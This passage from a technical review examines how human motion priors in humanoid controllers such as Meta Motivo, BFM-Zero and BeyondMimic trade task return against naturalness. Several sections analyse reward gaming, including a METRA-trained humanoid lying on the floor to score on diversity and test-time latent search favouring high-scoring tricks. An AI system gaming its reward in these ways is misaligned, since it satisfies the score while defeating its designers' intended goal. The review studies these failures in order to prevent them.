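| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Meta Motivo does best on the movements people perform most often in motion-capture recordings. The pattern also holds within several rows. The model earned between 0.75 and 0.86 for walking in a crouch forwards and sideways, but only 0.23 for doing so backwards. It earned 0.84 for a half-metre split and 0.42 for a one-metre split. On the rotation tasks, it earned 0.73 or more about one axis of the body, around 0.4 about another, and 0.03 or less about the third. People often turn on the spot and rarely somersault or cartwheel, which probably explains the difference between axes.

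Meta Motivo can hold a crawling position but has hardly learned to move in one, and the crawling average combines the two. In half of the crawling tasks, the humanoid only has to hold the position, and Meta Motivo earned about 0.9 on average, beating TD3 on one task. When it had to crawl at two metres per second, it earned between 0.05 and 0.08.

Methods that don't use forward-backward representations have the same difficulty. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for several other ways of representing states on the same tasks. None averaged more than about 11 points out of 300 on any of the moving crawls, whereas Meta Motivo scored between 15 and 23. These methods were also worse than Meta Motivo at holding a crawling position, so they may be weaker overall.

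Tirinzoni and colleagues say the model struggles with tasks far from the motion capture data, including movement on the ground. That fits the table, but they list the recordings by source collection and don't count how many show crawling or handstands. Some of the rare movements do appear in the data, since their map of the latent space includes recorded crawling, headstands and cartwheels.

In the arm-raising tasks, distance from the data is a less convincing explanation. Each task requires each hand to be low (below 0.8 metres), high (above 1.8) or at middle height (between 1.4 and 1.6). Meta Motivo averaged 0.82 on the four tasks without a hand at middle height and 0.37 on the five with at least one. ASE averaged 0.95 and 0.19 on the same two groups.

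On the task of holding both hands at middle height, Meta Motivo's five training runs averaged 87 points with a standard deviation of 98. With that much spread, at least one run must have scored above 170. All five runs used the same prior and recordings, so neither the prior nor the recordings ruled out the behaviour. The problem may be how precisely a latent can represent a height band 20 centimetres wide.

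### Poses from the recordings themselves

The pose tests make it easier to distinguish a pose's difficulty from its distance from the data, because all 50 poses come from the recordings, with 38 from training motions and 12 from test motions. The base model always reached the T-pose, the zombie pose and several other standing poses. It never reached 16 of the poses, including push-ups, handstands, a high side kick, and most ways of sitting and lying.

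Some of these failures were near misses. A pose counts as reached if the humanoid comes within a distance of 2 at any moment, measured over all joint positions and rotations together. A second measure, proximity, gives full credit within that distance and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 4. For the pose on hands and knees, the model succeeded 1% of the time but had a proximity of 0.73. A humanoid that held still at a distance of about 2.5 would score about the same. That would be close enough for many purposes, and the raters' more generous judgements support this.

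The high side kick failed completely, with a proximity of 0.03. The recording presumably shows the leg passing through that position at speed, but the test requires the humanoid to be there with zero velocity. During training, Meta Motivo's discriminator receives velocities as well as positions, so holding a pose still can be quite unlike anything in the data even when the pose itself comes from the data.

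### How much of the cost comes from the prior

At least three results suggest that limitations other than the preference for human movement account for part of the 39% loss in return relative to TD3.

With the same kind of prior, the larger model raised return from 0.61 to 0.72 of TD3's and the share of poses reached from 48% to 66%. A smaller network can fail at a handstand because it hasn't learned enough about balance, whether or not the prior discourages handstands.

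Better inference also helps without any retraining. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, kept the published networks fixed and changed only the latent computed from each reward. Their method, BLS, sorts the stored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$, then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-R_z(s)} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{R_z(s)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(R_z(s)-R_{z_0}(s)\right)^2\right]$$

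Here $R_z$ is the reward that $z$ represents, and $z_0$ is the latent from ordinary regression. The first two terms push $R_z$ up on good states and down on bad ones, most strongly for states that are in the wrong order. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the new reward close to the original estimate. This objective helps when high-reward states are rare, because ordinary regression then fits the many low-reward states well and the few high-reward ones poorly.

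Across the 45 tasks, refining Meta Motivo's usual latents in this way raised the normalised return from 0.613 to 0.700. When the refinement started from plain least-squares latents, the return rose from 0.496 to 0.648. The policies and the penalty used in training them did not change, so more than a fifth of the gap to TD3 came from choosing the wrong latent. But Tu and colleagues measured return, so their result does not show whether people would judge the new behaviour more successful or equally natural.

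For the pose tasks, Goal-TD3 is close to a control. It is a single policy trained to reach poses from the recordings, with a reward for getting close and none for moving like a person. It reached 44% of the test poses, slightly fewer than Meta Motivo's base model, while separate TD3 agents reached nearly all of them. Most of Meta Motivo's shortfall on poses may therefore come from training one network to do many things. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations bias the multi-task methods, but in Goal-TD3 any such bias would have to come from the poses it was trained on.

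How much the prior itself reduces task performance remains unknown. The reduction probably varies by task, with little or none for standing and perhaps a considerable one for somersaults.

### Changing parts of the training

Tirinzoni and colleagues retrained the model with parts removed or replaced, which shows what the prior contributes to performance. They report most of these results as plots.

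In one test, the team changed the mixture of latents used to train the model. Training only on the latents of recorded motions lowered its scores on the reward tasks and, to the team's surprise, did not improve its motion tracking. Training only on random latents made it substantially worse at everything. The model evidently needs training on some behaviour beyond the recordings to do well on new rewards, but training on random latents alone makes too little use of the recordings.

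Removing the task term $F^{\top}z$ from the actor's loss, so that the policy only imitated, also lowered both reward and tracking scores. Imitation alone therefore does not explain the model's ability to earn rewards. Hiding the latent from the discriminator made tracking worse but hardly changed the reward scores. Reward performance seems to depend mainly on the humanoid staying among human-like states, and less on each latent matching a particular clip.

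They also compared the discriminator with behaviour cloning, a simpler way of keeping a policy near the data. Behaviour cloning adds the term $-\alpha_{\text{BC}}\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_z(a \mid s)]$ to the loss, which makes the policy more likely to choose the action $a$ that the data pairs with the state $s$. Motion capture data contains no actions, so the team used an already trained version of the model to supply them.

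The discriminator did better than behaviour cloning on both rewards and tracking, even though only behaviour cloning used these labels. This may be because the discriminator also evaluates the states that the policy reaches on its own, whereas behaviour cloning only trains the policy on what to do in recorded states, which a humanoid soon leaves once it starts to topple.

For this comparison, the Meta Motivo paper tested three strengths of the discriminator's penalty, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and chose the weakest because it performed best. The paper does not report how raters judged the three versions, so we can't tell how much naturalness increases with each further loss of return.

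The resulting prior is looser than those of ASE and CALM. When Tirinzoni and colleagues ran policies from random latents, Meta Motivo's movements differed more from one another, with an average distance of 4.7 between pairs, against 3.9 for ASE and 3.4 for CALM. Its movements also covered more of the recorded motions, but most were further from the nearest recording than ASE's and CALM's were. The researchers take this as evidence that the model did more than copy the recordings. It also means the prior allows more behaviour that no person showed, and they acknowledge that the model sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing.

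### Whether the prior prevented gaming

Tirinzoni and colleagues warn that an agent can hack a vague reward by earning a high score with very unnatural behaviour. They did not count how often this happened, and nearly all of their evidence is about how unnatural the behaviour is.

The success ratings are the best available check for reward gaming, because raters judged the described goal without seeing the reward. They judged TD3 about as successful as Meta Motivo on the 45 rewards. If TD3 had often gamed these rewards, raters should have marked it as failing despite its high returns. It may still have gamed a few tasks, but it clearly didn't usually earn high scores through exploits. The designers had already included limits on speed, height and direction, so there was probably little gaming left for a prior to prevent. Tirinzoni and colleagues reported no success ratings for the vague rewards,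 where gaming was much more likely.

The human-likeness score cannot fill this gap, because the 83% includes natural-looking failures.

TD3 also optimises each reward much harder. It trained for as many steps on one task as Meta Motivo did on its whole repertoire, and a strong optimiser is more likely to find an exploit. Even if Meta Motivo had gamed fewer rewards, the reason could have been the prior, weaker optimisation or both. This is less of a problem for the human-likeness result, because weak optimisation does not make an agent move like a person and usually makes it fall over.

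The same model without the prior is the obvious control, but it is too weak to show which exploits a capable model would find. With no recordings to guide its exploration, it can barely stand and scores 24, while the model with the prior scores 152.

In another attempt, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward model on all 30 million steps of experience that Meta Motivo had gathered. This removed the need to explore, but the model still did substantially worse than Meta Motivo. It also used advantage weighting, which favours the better actions in the stored data, so it had a prior too.

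A two-legged walker allows a fairer comparison, because its body is simple enough for an exploration algorithm to gather the varied experience needed to train the forward-backward model without a prior. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 42 unseen running, spinning and crawling tasks. Without the prior, it earned 0.52 of the return of specialised TD3 agents, or 0.60 when its data also included demonstrations. With the prior, it earned 0.71, and a version whose discriminator ignored the latent earned 0.77. The prior increased return here, but the demonstrations came from TD3 agents trained on similar tasks, so the prior favoured near-optimal behaviour instead of human movement, and nobody checked whether the model gamed its rewards.

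The clearest exploit in the study occurred in pretraining with METRA, a method that learns skills without recordings by rewarding behaviours for being different from one another. In every run, whatever the settings, the humanoid fell to the floor and lay still in various positions. This scored well on METRA's objective because lying in different positions counts as diverse, but it produced no useful skills. The model reached none of the test poses and tracked none of the motions.

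When Tirinzoni and colleagues combined METRA with ASE's discriminator, the combination reached 24% of the poses and tracked 56% of the test motions. A prior can therefore prevent a degenerate solution such as lying on the floor. This case is easy, though, because a discriminator can readily tell a humanoid that always lies down from recordings of people who mostly stand and walk. Also, the researchers used this objective to train skills; it was not a reward supplied by a user afterwards.

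The MPPI planner, which has no prior, averaged 178.5 on the 45 rewards, and the larger Meta Motivo averaged 179.9. Having people rate these two agents on the vague rewards would have been a better-matched test, because it would have compared their success at nearly equal optimising ability, but the human study included only TD3 and Meta Motivo.

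## Priors on physical robots: BFM-Zero and BeyondMimic

Unlike a simulated humanoid, a real robot can break a joint by throwing itself at a target. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted Meta Motivo's pretraining method to the Unitree G1, the same model of robot that Zhang and colleagues taught to play tennis. A user can prompt the resulting policy in the same ways as Meta Motivo.

### Preparing the policy for a real body

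Meta Motivo's policy receives the complete state of the simulated body, but the G1's sensors supply much less. At each step, BFM-Zero's policy gets 64 numbers: the position and velocity of each of the 29 joints, the rotation speed of the pelvis and the direction of gravity. It has no direct reading of the robot's height or speed over the ground, although many rewards depend on them. Li and colleagues therefore also give it the observations and commands from the previous four steps, which help it estimate what it cannot measure. The critics run only during training, in the simulator, so they can also use the full state of 463 numbers.

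Li and colleagues also randomise the simulated physics to prepare the policy for a real robot, which no simulator matches exactly. The simulator varies the mass of each body part by up to 5%, shifts the torso's centre of mass by up to two centimetres, and varies friction and joint calibration. It also adds noise to the sensor readings and pushes the robot.

Randomisation should also make it harder to game the reward with tricks that depend on particular simulator settings. For example, sliding along on hooked legs is less useful if it fails whenever the friction changes. A policy could still exploit a flaw present in every version of the simulator.

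The last addition is a separate critic for physical penalties. The policy learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[F^{\top}z + \alpha_D\,Q_D + \alpha_R\,Q_R\right]$$

The first two terms, for the reward and for resemblance to the recordings, come from Meta Motivo. The new critic, $Q_R$, predicts the discounted sum of six penalties. The weights are $\alpha_D = 0.05$ for resemblance and $\alpha_R = 0.02$ for the penalties. Meta Motivo's weight for resemblance was 0.01, although the two are not strictly comparable because the bodies and the training differ.

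### Why a human-like robot still needs penalties

| Penalty | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | 10 | Pushing a joint to the end of its range |
| Ankle roll | 4 | Tilting the ankles sideways |
| Foot slip | 2 | Sliding the feet along the ground |
| Self-contact | 1 | Knocking parts of the body together |
| Foot orientation | 0.4 | Tilting the feet |
| Action rate | 0.1 | Changing the joint commands abruptly |

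The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a larger weight does not necessarily mean a stronger penalty. All six penalties shape the policy before any user writes a reward.

Li and colleagues explain that a joint at its limit can be hard to simulate and that reaching the limit may damage the robot. They report no version trained without the penalties, so it is unknown how often the motion prior alone would have allowed such behaviour. But resemblance to human movement could not have ruled it out. The discriminator receives the robot's positions and velocities, not the commands sent to its motors. Rapidly alternating commands could strain the motors while barely moving the body, which would be hard to detect from positions and velocities. The recordings also come from human bodies, which have different weak points. A person can brush an arm against their ribs without harm, but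 the same contact might scrape or jam a robot.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence from the same model of robot. They trained it to track recordings with a reward that specifies how the main parts of the body should move at every moment, which leaves much less freedom than a discriminator does. They still added penalties for joint limits, abrupt commands and self-collision, and call all three critical for matching the simulation to the real robot.

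Physical penalties can prevent some reward gaming as well as damage. A G1 sliding on hooked legs would incur the penalties for self-contact and foot slip even if the discriminator missed the movement. But a G1 that walked backwards when the user wanted it to go forwards would incur none of the six penalties.

The penalties can also discourage wanted behaviour. BeyondMimic's trackers, which have no penalty for foot slip, can make the G1 moonwalk, but BFM-Zero's training would penalise the sliding feet.

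### What the move to a deployable model cost

Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised version they call "privileged". All of its networks receive the full state, and it trains and runs in a simulator with fixed physics. They tested both on 24 rewards, from standing and walking to combinations such as turning with raised arms. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and each test lasts 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500. For tracking and pose reaching, the score is the error in joint angles, so lower is better.

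| Model and test | Reward return | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Deployable, randomised physics | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Deployable, in a second simulator | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The deployable model's return was 25.9% lower than the privileged model's, while its error was only 2.5% higher in tracking and 10.7% higher in pose reaching. The errors combine all 29 joints, so an error of 1.10 radians corresponds to about 12 degrees per joint.

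Both models have a motion prior, so the lost return does not measure how much having one reduces return. The comparison also changes the policy's inputs, the training physics and the test physics together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues did not train a separate agent for each reward, which leaves no reference for normalising the return. It therefore remains unclear how much of the missing 278 points any controller could have earned.

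Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why performance fell most on rewards. Many of the rewards are sparse, so a robot that narrowly misses the required speed or height can lose most of its score, whereas a slightly wrong joint angle adds only slightly to a tracking error. They also suspect reward inference, which computes the latent for a reward by averaging over stored states that now come from many robots with different physics. The latent for a pose comes directly from the pose.

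### One reward, several behaviours

Li and colleagues infer a latent by averaging over 400,000 states sampled from a store of about five million. Each repetition draws a different sample, so it can produce a different policy. Scores were fairly consistent across repetitions when the reward was for moving at 0.3 metres per second, but a few repetitions scored very badly when it was for standing still with the pelvis more than 60 centimetres above the ground.

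Standing still is one of the easiest tasks for a humanoid, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues suspect that the randomised training data makes inference from a sample less reliable. The rarity of motionless states may contribute, because a robot is seldom still when it is practising movements and the simulator is pushing it. If only one stored state in 20,000 earned the standing reward, the sample would contain about 20 such states, and a few unusual ones could noticeably change the latent.

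Sampling can also produce several acceptable solutions to the same reward. For example, one reward was for standing with one wrist above a metre and the other between 0.6 and 0.8 metres, and latents from different samples made the real robot do this in visibly different ways. Li and colleagues present this variety as an advantage. The reward does not fully specify the behaviour, so the sample of stored states helps determine the rest.

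Running the same inference twice may therefore produce different behaviours, so someone who finds a latent that works should save it as well as the reward. It is also sensible to compute several latents and watch the behaviour each one produces in simulation before using the real robot. If the behaviours differ greatly, the reward may leave something important unspecified, or the stored states may represent it badly. A person choosing among the latents by eye can check the behaviour against the intended goal. Automatically choosing the latent with the highest return skips that check and is more likely to select an exploit.

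Li and colleagues obtained higher returns by inferring latents from the human recordings than from the robot's own training experience. They think this may be because the recordings don't contain randomised physics.

Using the recordings also tightens the prior, because bonuses and penalties for movements that nobody recorded no longer affect the latent.

### Rewards on the robot and the 40 recordings behind them

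On the real G1, Li and colleagues tried rewards for moving and turning at set speeds, holding the wrists at set heights, and lowering the pelvis to sit, crouch or walk low. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. They also searched over latents to help it balance on one leg while carrying a load.

The robot results are demonstrations without success rates. The rewards also leave few loopholes. The locomotion rewards, for example, set the direction of travel relative to the way the robot faces, which rules out the backward walking that Vainshtein and colleagues saw.

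The robot also stayed steady when someone kicked its leg, stepped back after a hard push, and stood up naturally after someone pulled it to the ground. When given a goal pose it could not physically reach, it settled into a natural pose close to the target. This is the closest the study comes to testing a bad instruction, and the result is encouraging. But an impossible pose is an easier test than a misspecified reward, because the wrong behaviour does not earn a high score.

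All of this depends on LAFAN1, a collection of 40 recordings, each several minutes long. They include walking, running, dancing, jumping, fighting, and falling and getting up. Li and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, because the recordings affect the range and quality of the robot's behaviour.

In a further experiment, the team trained on parts of the AMASS collection instead of LAFAN1, and performance on the rewards dropped. Larger networks improved performance only mildly, whichever recordings the team trained them on. The team ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance. They did not check for reward gaming.

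### BeyondMimic: steering a diffusion model with a cost

BFM-Zero builds the motion prior and the penalties into its policy before the user supplies a reward. BeyondMimic keeps the prior and the task separate until the robot moves. Its diffusion model learns which short stretches of movement are likely, and the user steers it with a cost function, which is low for wanted movement and high for unwanted movement.

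For training data, Liao and colleagues run their trackers in simulation and store the resulting states and commands. The diffusion model receives the last four steps and generates a trajectory covering the next 16:

$$\tau = [a_t,\, s_{t+1},\, \ldots,\, s_{t+16},\, a_{t+16}]$$

The model learns to remove noise from stored trajectories. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 rounds, which takes about 20 milliseconds in total. It generates states along with joint commands because a cost function usually concerns where the body goes, which is hard to express through joint commands.

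Steering happens during these rounds, through what researchers call classifier guidance. It starts from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\tau \mid \tau^*) \propto p(\tau)\,p(\tau^* \mid \tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory under the diffusion model and $\tau^*$ stands for the optimal trajectory. Liao and colleagues assume that the last factor is proportional to $e^{-G(\tau)}$, where $G$ is the cost. Taking logarithms then gives the direction in which guidance pushes the trajectory:

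$$\nabla_\tau\left[\log p(\tau) - G(\tau)\right] = \nabla_\tau \log p(\tau) - \nabla_\tau G(\tau)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\tau$ stands for the direction in which to change $\tau$ to increase the quantity after it fastest.

The first term moves the trajectory towards behaviour that is common in the data, and the second moves it towards a lower cost.

### How the strength of guidance changes the prior

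The published equation has no separate setting for the strength of guidance, but multiplying the cost by a number $w$ has the same effect. The target distribution is then proportional to $p(\tau)\,e^{-wG(\tau)}$. One trajectory is more probable than another under this target if it has the higher value of

$$\log p(\tau) - w\,G(\tau)$$

Suppose that an awkward lunge is 1,000 times less likely than a normal step but lowers the cost by 5. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the normal step scores higher when $w = 1$. When $w = 2$, the lunge scores higher because its cost advantage doubles to 10. The prior in BeyondMimic therefore makes unusual movement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

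Guidance that is too weak can make the robot miss the goal. Suppose that speeds in the data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-3)^2$ because the user wants 3 metres per second. The most probable speed is then

$$v = \frac{4 \times 1 + w \times 3}{4 + w}$$

where 4 is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. This gives 1.4 metres per second for $w = 1$ and 2.0 for $w = 4$. With $w = 36$ the speed reaches 2.8, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. At that point the model has seen almost no examples of what it is trying to do.

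A BeyondMimic user can weaken the prior for an unusual task and restore it for an ordinary one, but can also accidentally disable most of it by writing a cost function with large values. In BFM-Zero and Meta Motivo, by contrast, multiplying a reward by 100 has no effect.

*Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) describes the same trade-off for robot planning, but puts the adjustable exponent on the prior, as $p(\tau)^{\lambda_{\text{prior}}}$. Image generators usually leave this exponent at 1 and strengthen the guidance instead. This works because their training data already contains the kind of image the user wants. A robot in a new environment may need a path unlike any in its data, and lowering the exponent gives the cost more influence.

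These formulas describe the intended distribution, which guidance only approximates. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews evidence from image models, where guided samples do not faithfully follow the target distribution and large guidance weights push pixel values to their extremes.

Animation models can fail in a way that is closer to reward gaming. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (Karunratanakul, 2023) reports that when guidance specifies a character's position at only a few moments, the model may ignore the guidance, or the character may suddenly warp to the right place only at those moments. The warping satisfies the cost without producing the intended movement.

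A physical robot cannot warp, but its diffusion model can predict a trajectory that the robot will not follow. The cost applies to the predicted states, so guidance could lower it by making the prediction less accurate. BeyondMimic limits this risk by generating a new trajectory from the robot's actual state as it moves.

### Tasks and failures

Liao and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of cost. For joystick control, the cost is half the squared difference between the predicted horizontal velocity and the requested one, summed over the predicted steps. For obstacle avoidance, it rises steeply as any part of the body approaches an object. For walking to a waypoint, the cost at each step is

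$$(1-e^{-2d})\,\|p - g\|^2 + e^{-2d}\,\|v\|^2$$

where $p$ is the robot's position, $v$ its velocity, $g$ the target position and $d$ the current distance to the target in metres. At one metre, 86% of the weight is on position. At ten centimetres, 82% is on velocity, which makes the robot slow down and stop. With a cost based on distance alone, walking quickly through the target could look attractive, so here too the designers built part of the intended goal into the formula. The price is some precision, since a robot standing still ten centimetres away pays only about 0.002 per step.

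The main quantitative test compared two ways of describing the robot's body to the diffusion model. Liao and colleagues ran each version 50 times on each task. In the joystick task, the robot had to follow commands to go forward, backward, turn left and turn right, for three seconds each.

| Description of the body | Walking despite pushes | Joystick control |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the body parts | 100% | 80% |
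| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

The version that used joint angles could often walk by itself but failed every time under joystick guidance, even after careful tuning. Liao and colleagues think this version was already fragile and that guidance pushed it further from the data. Small errors in joint angles add up along a limb, so its predictions are less reliable. A learned prior offers little protection if guidance takes the model into states where its predictions are poor.

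Even the better version failed on a fifth of the joystick runs. The published score counts both losing balance and not following a command as failures, so it doesn't show how often the prior kept the robot from following a command. Liao and colleagues do describe such cases elsewhere. When the requested skill is too different from the current one, the model often gets stuck in the current skill, and the robot moves naturally but misses the goal.

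This diffusion model was trained only on walking. In a November 2025 revision, Liao and colleagues moved to a latent diffusion model that covers more agile skills, and added a task in which the model fills in the movement between given poses. *Science Robotics* published the work in August 2026. According to NetEase's *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻”* (2026), the robot can now go smoothly from joystick-controlled walking into a roll or a spinning kick and back, so the team has overcome at least some of the difficulty with changing skills.

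The team also asked 77 people to compare BeyondMimic's walking and running with those of Unitree's own controller. The participants judged BeyondMimic more natural in 70.8% of comparisons, according to Qubit's *Így táncol, sprintel, cigánykerekezik és rugdalózik egy robot, ha emberektől tanul mozogni* (2026). The comparison did not measure task success.

The two systems respond differently to falls. BFM-Zero starts 30% of its training episodes from a fall, and its robot gets up by itself. BeyondMimic's diffusion model tends to keep the robot nearly still after a fall or when something blocks its way. Liao and colleagues value this because an operator can safely reposition the robot, whereas policies from reinforcement learning often move erratically. Staying still fails the task, but it is probably safer around people than erratic movement.

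Neither BFM-Zero nor BeyondMimic reports a test with a deliberately misspecified reward or cost. The task objectives in both papers are close to what the designers wanted, so low scores mostly reflect missed goals. For BeyondMimic, such a test would also need to vary the guidance strength, because the same mistaken cost could be harmless at one strength and override the prior at another.

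## Searching harder at test time: latent search and InterEvolve

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero turn a reward into a latent with one calculation, then run the policy that latent selects. A user who dislikes the result can try other latents in a simulator and move towards those that earn more reward. This usually raises the return but weakens the protection against a badly written reward. Simulated runs measure the supplied reward directly, so the outcome no longer depends on which states the model stored or how much of the reward a latent can represent. The training penalty is then the only one of the three filters left between a reward and Meta Motivo's behaviour.

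### Balancing on one leg

Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the torso of their G1 robot and gave BFM-Zero the latent for a one-legged pose. The robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then looked for a better latent with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of latents around a starting point, runs each one in simulation, centres the next batch on the best few, and repeats. The score of a run is

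$$J(z) = \sum_t \left[r_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \alpha_R \sum_k c_k(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the $c_k$ are physical penalties like those in pretraining. The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 when the right foot is more than 15 centimetres off the ground with no unwanted contact, and 0 otherwise. With the new latent, the real robot balanced for over 15 seconds. None of the network's weights changed.

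Without the contact condition, a robot lying on its back with one foot in the air would earn the full task reward.

Li and colleagues also searched over a sequence of latents to improve a leap on ground with altered friction. Using 2,048 candidates and six rounds of refinement, the search reduced tracking error by about 29%. Searching over sequences allows rapid switching between latents, which made ASE's character jitter. The risk was small here because the reward compared the robot with a recorded leap at every moment.

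### ReLA and LoLA

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretrained models contain better policies than the ones reward inference selects. They developed two ways to search for such policies and tested both on 64 tasks, including the 45 humanoid rewards from the Meta Motivo study.

ReLA (residual latent adaptation) splits the value of an action into two parts:

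$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r - R_{z_r}}(s,a)$$

Here $z_r$ is the latent inferred from the reward $r$, and $R_{z_r}$ is the reward that this latent represents. The pretrained model already estimates the first part. The second part is the value of the reward that the latent leaves out, which ReLA trains a small network to predict from simulated runs. ReLA then adjusts $z$ to increase the total.

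This recovers lost detail in the reward, including its faults. In the earlier example with standing, walking and running, a faulty reward gave 10 for a dive, but the inferred latent represented a reward of only 1.52 for it because the store held no dives. If the humanoid dives during the search, ReLA's extra network can learn the missing 8.48.

LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation) does without the extra network. It runs several latents from the same starting state and scores each one by

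$$r_1 + \gamma\,r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}\,r_n + \gamma^n\,\hat V_z(s_n)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the rewards from the first $n$ steps, and $\hat V_z(s_n)$ is the pretrained model's estimate of the reward still to come. The estimate's weight is only 0.13 when $n = 100$ and 0.006 when $n = 250$, so almost all of the score is reward the humanoid actually earned. LoLA compares each latent's score with the average score of the others and moves towards the better latents. It needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and a physical robot can't be restarted this way.

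On the humanoid tasks, the two methods raised returns 40 to 50% above those of the inferred latents. LoLA gained about 40% within 20 episodes, or a little over three minutes of simulated movement. If that figure applies to the average return, it would raise Meta Motivo's base model from 0.61 to about 0.85 of TD3's return. All these policies came from the same regularised pretraining, so the prior had not ruled out the better behaviour. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the prior still makes it harder for reward inference to identify the best policy.

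In a separate test on simpler bodies, Sikchi and colleagues searched for latents using either the supplied reward or the version of it that the model can represent. The supplied reward consistently gave better results. This helps the user when the reward is right, but the search will also optimise for any mistakes in it. They measured only return, so it is unknown whether the humanoid still moved like a person after the search.

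### Searching without a simulator

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* estimates the return from stored states instead of running each latent. The product $F^{\top}B$ already predicts how much more often a policy visits a state than the data does. Averaging it over starting states gives an occupancy ratio:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]^{\top}B(s)$$

A ratio of 3 means that the policy would spend three times as large a share of its time in $s$ as the stored data does. The method then adjusts $z$ to maximise

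$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_z(s_i)\,(r_i-\bar r) - \lambda_\chi\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(w_z(s_i)-1\right)^2 - \lambda_z\,\|z-z_0\|^2$$

The first term estimates the return, with the average reward $\bar r$ subtracted. The second penalises policies that visit states at very different rates from the data. This data is the model's own training experience, which includes its falls and failures as well as human-like movement. The third term keeps the latent near its starting point $z_0$.

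A dive can directly raise this estimate only if it is in the stored data, but even a rare one can do so. Suppose that 0.1% of the stored states earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and that the method could choose each ratio freely. With $\lambda_\chi = 0.01$, the best setting in tests on the humanoid, the second term would let the ratio for the rewarded states rise to about 50, so the policy would spend 5% of its time in them. With $\lambda_\chi = 0.5$, the ratio would rise only to about 2. The third term and the limits of the latent space restrict the ratio further.

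The average return on the 45 humanoid tasks rose only from 163.8 to 169.2, with improvements on 31 tasks and losses on 14. One task, holding one hand high and the other low, went from 43 to 241 and accounts for about four-fifths of the net gain. The return on the one-metre split fell from 132 to 53, and four of the five tasks with a hand at middle height also got worse. The search may well have raised the estimated return on these tasks while the real return fell. In tests on simpler bodies, 200 search steps gave a lower return than 100, which the paper also attributes to over-optimisation, although the difference was under half a percent.

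### Staying inside the prior

| Method | What changes at test time | Source of feedback | What restrains the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFM-Zero's search | The latent | Simulated runs | Physical penalties |
| ReLA | The latent and a small value network | Simulated runs | No explicit limit |
| LoLA | The latent | Simulated runs from chosen states | No explicit limit |
| *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* | The latent | Stored states | Penalties for leaving the data or the first latent |
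| Ordinary fine-tuning | All the policy's weights | Simulated runs | No explicit limit |

The first four methods can only choose among policies that pretraining has already shaped. This includes ReLA, because its extra network corrects the estimate of an action's value and never issues joint commands. Ordinary fine-tuning can learn corrections outside the prior, but when Sikchi and colleagues tried it on the humanoid, the policy lost its skills within a few steps and did not quickly recover them. Full fine-tuning of MaskedMimic instead made the movement look less human.

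Choosing only among pretrained policies is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because Meta Motivo's prior is probably least reliable far from the latents of recorded clips, and most of the latent space is far from any given clip. In 256 dimensions, a random latent is typically nearly at right angles to a given clip's latent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.06. LoLA stayed closer to the inferred latent than ReLA did, which offers some protection if the inferred latent was close to human movement.

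If one latent in 1,000 produces a high-scoring trick, a single draw will almost certainly miss it, but 2,048 independent draws have an 87% chance of including it. The search will then favour that latent because it has the best score.

Some newer models combine search with reward inference. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) train an agent on reward-free experience and some known rewards. The agent can then learn about a new reward from its own attempts at test time.

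### InterEvolve: rewriting the reward

Latent search keeps the reward fixed, whereas *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) searches over rewards and uses a frozen controller to turn each one into movement. Its tasks involve a G1 robot moving boxes.

The controller extends BFM-Zero, which cannot observe objects. Xu and colleagues kept BFM-Zero's networks frozen and added new ones that receive the object's position, its motion and its distance from each part of the robot's body. The new networks add corrections to the original joint commands, so the controller can move in ways BFM-Zero would not. Xu and colleagues trained them on 3,866 recordings of people handling boxes and suitcases, using a separate discriminator and separate physical penalties, and then froze them too.

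A language model writes the reward as a short program with one or more stages. The final program for putting a box on a table and letting go has two. The first-stage reward is

$$1.46\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{h-0.85}{0.05}\right)c + 0.44\,v_{\text{target}} - 0.21\,\|v\|$$

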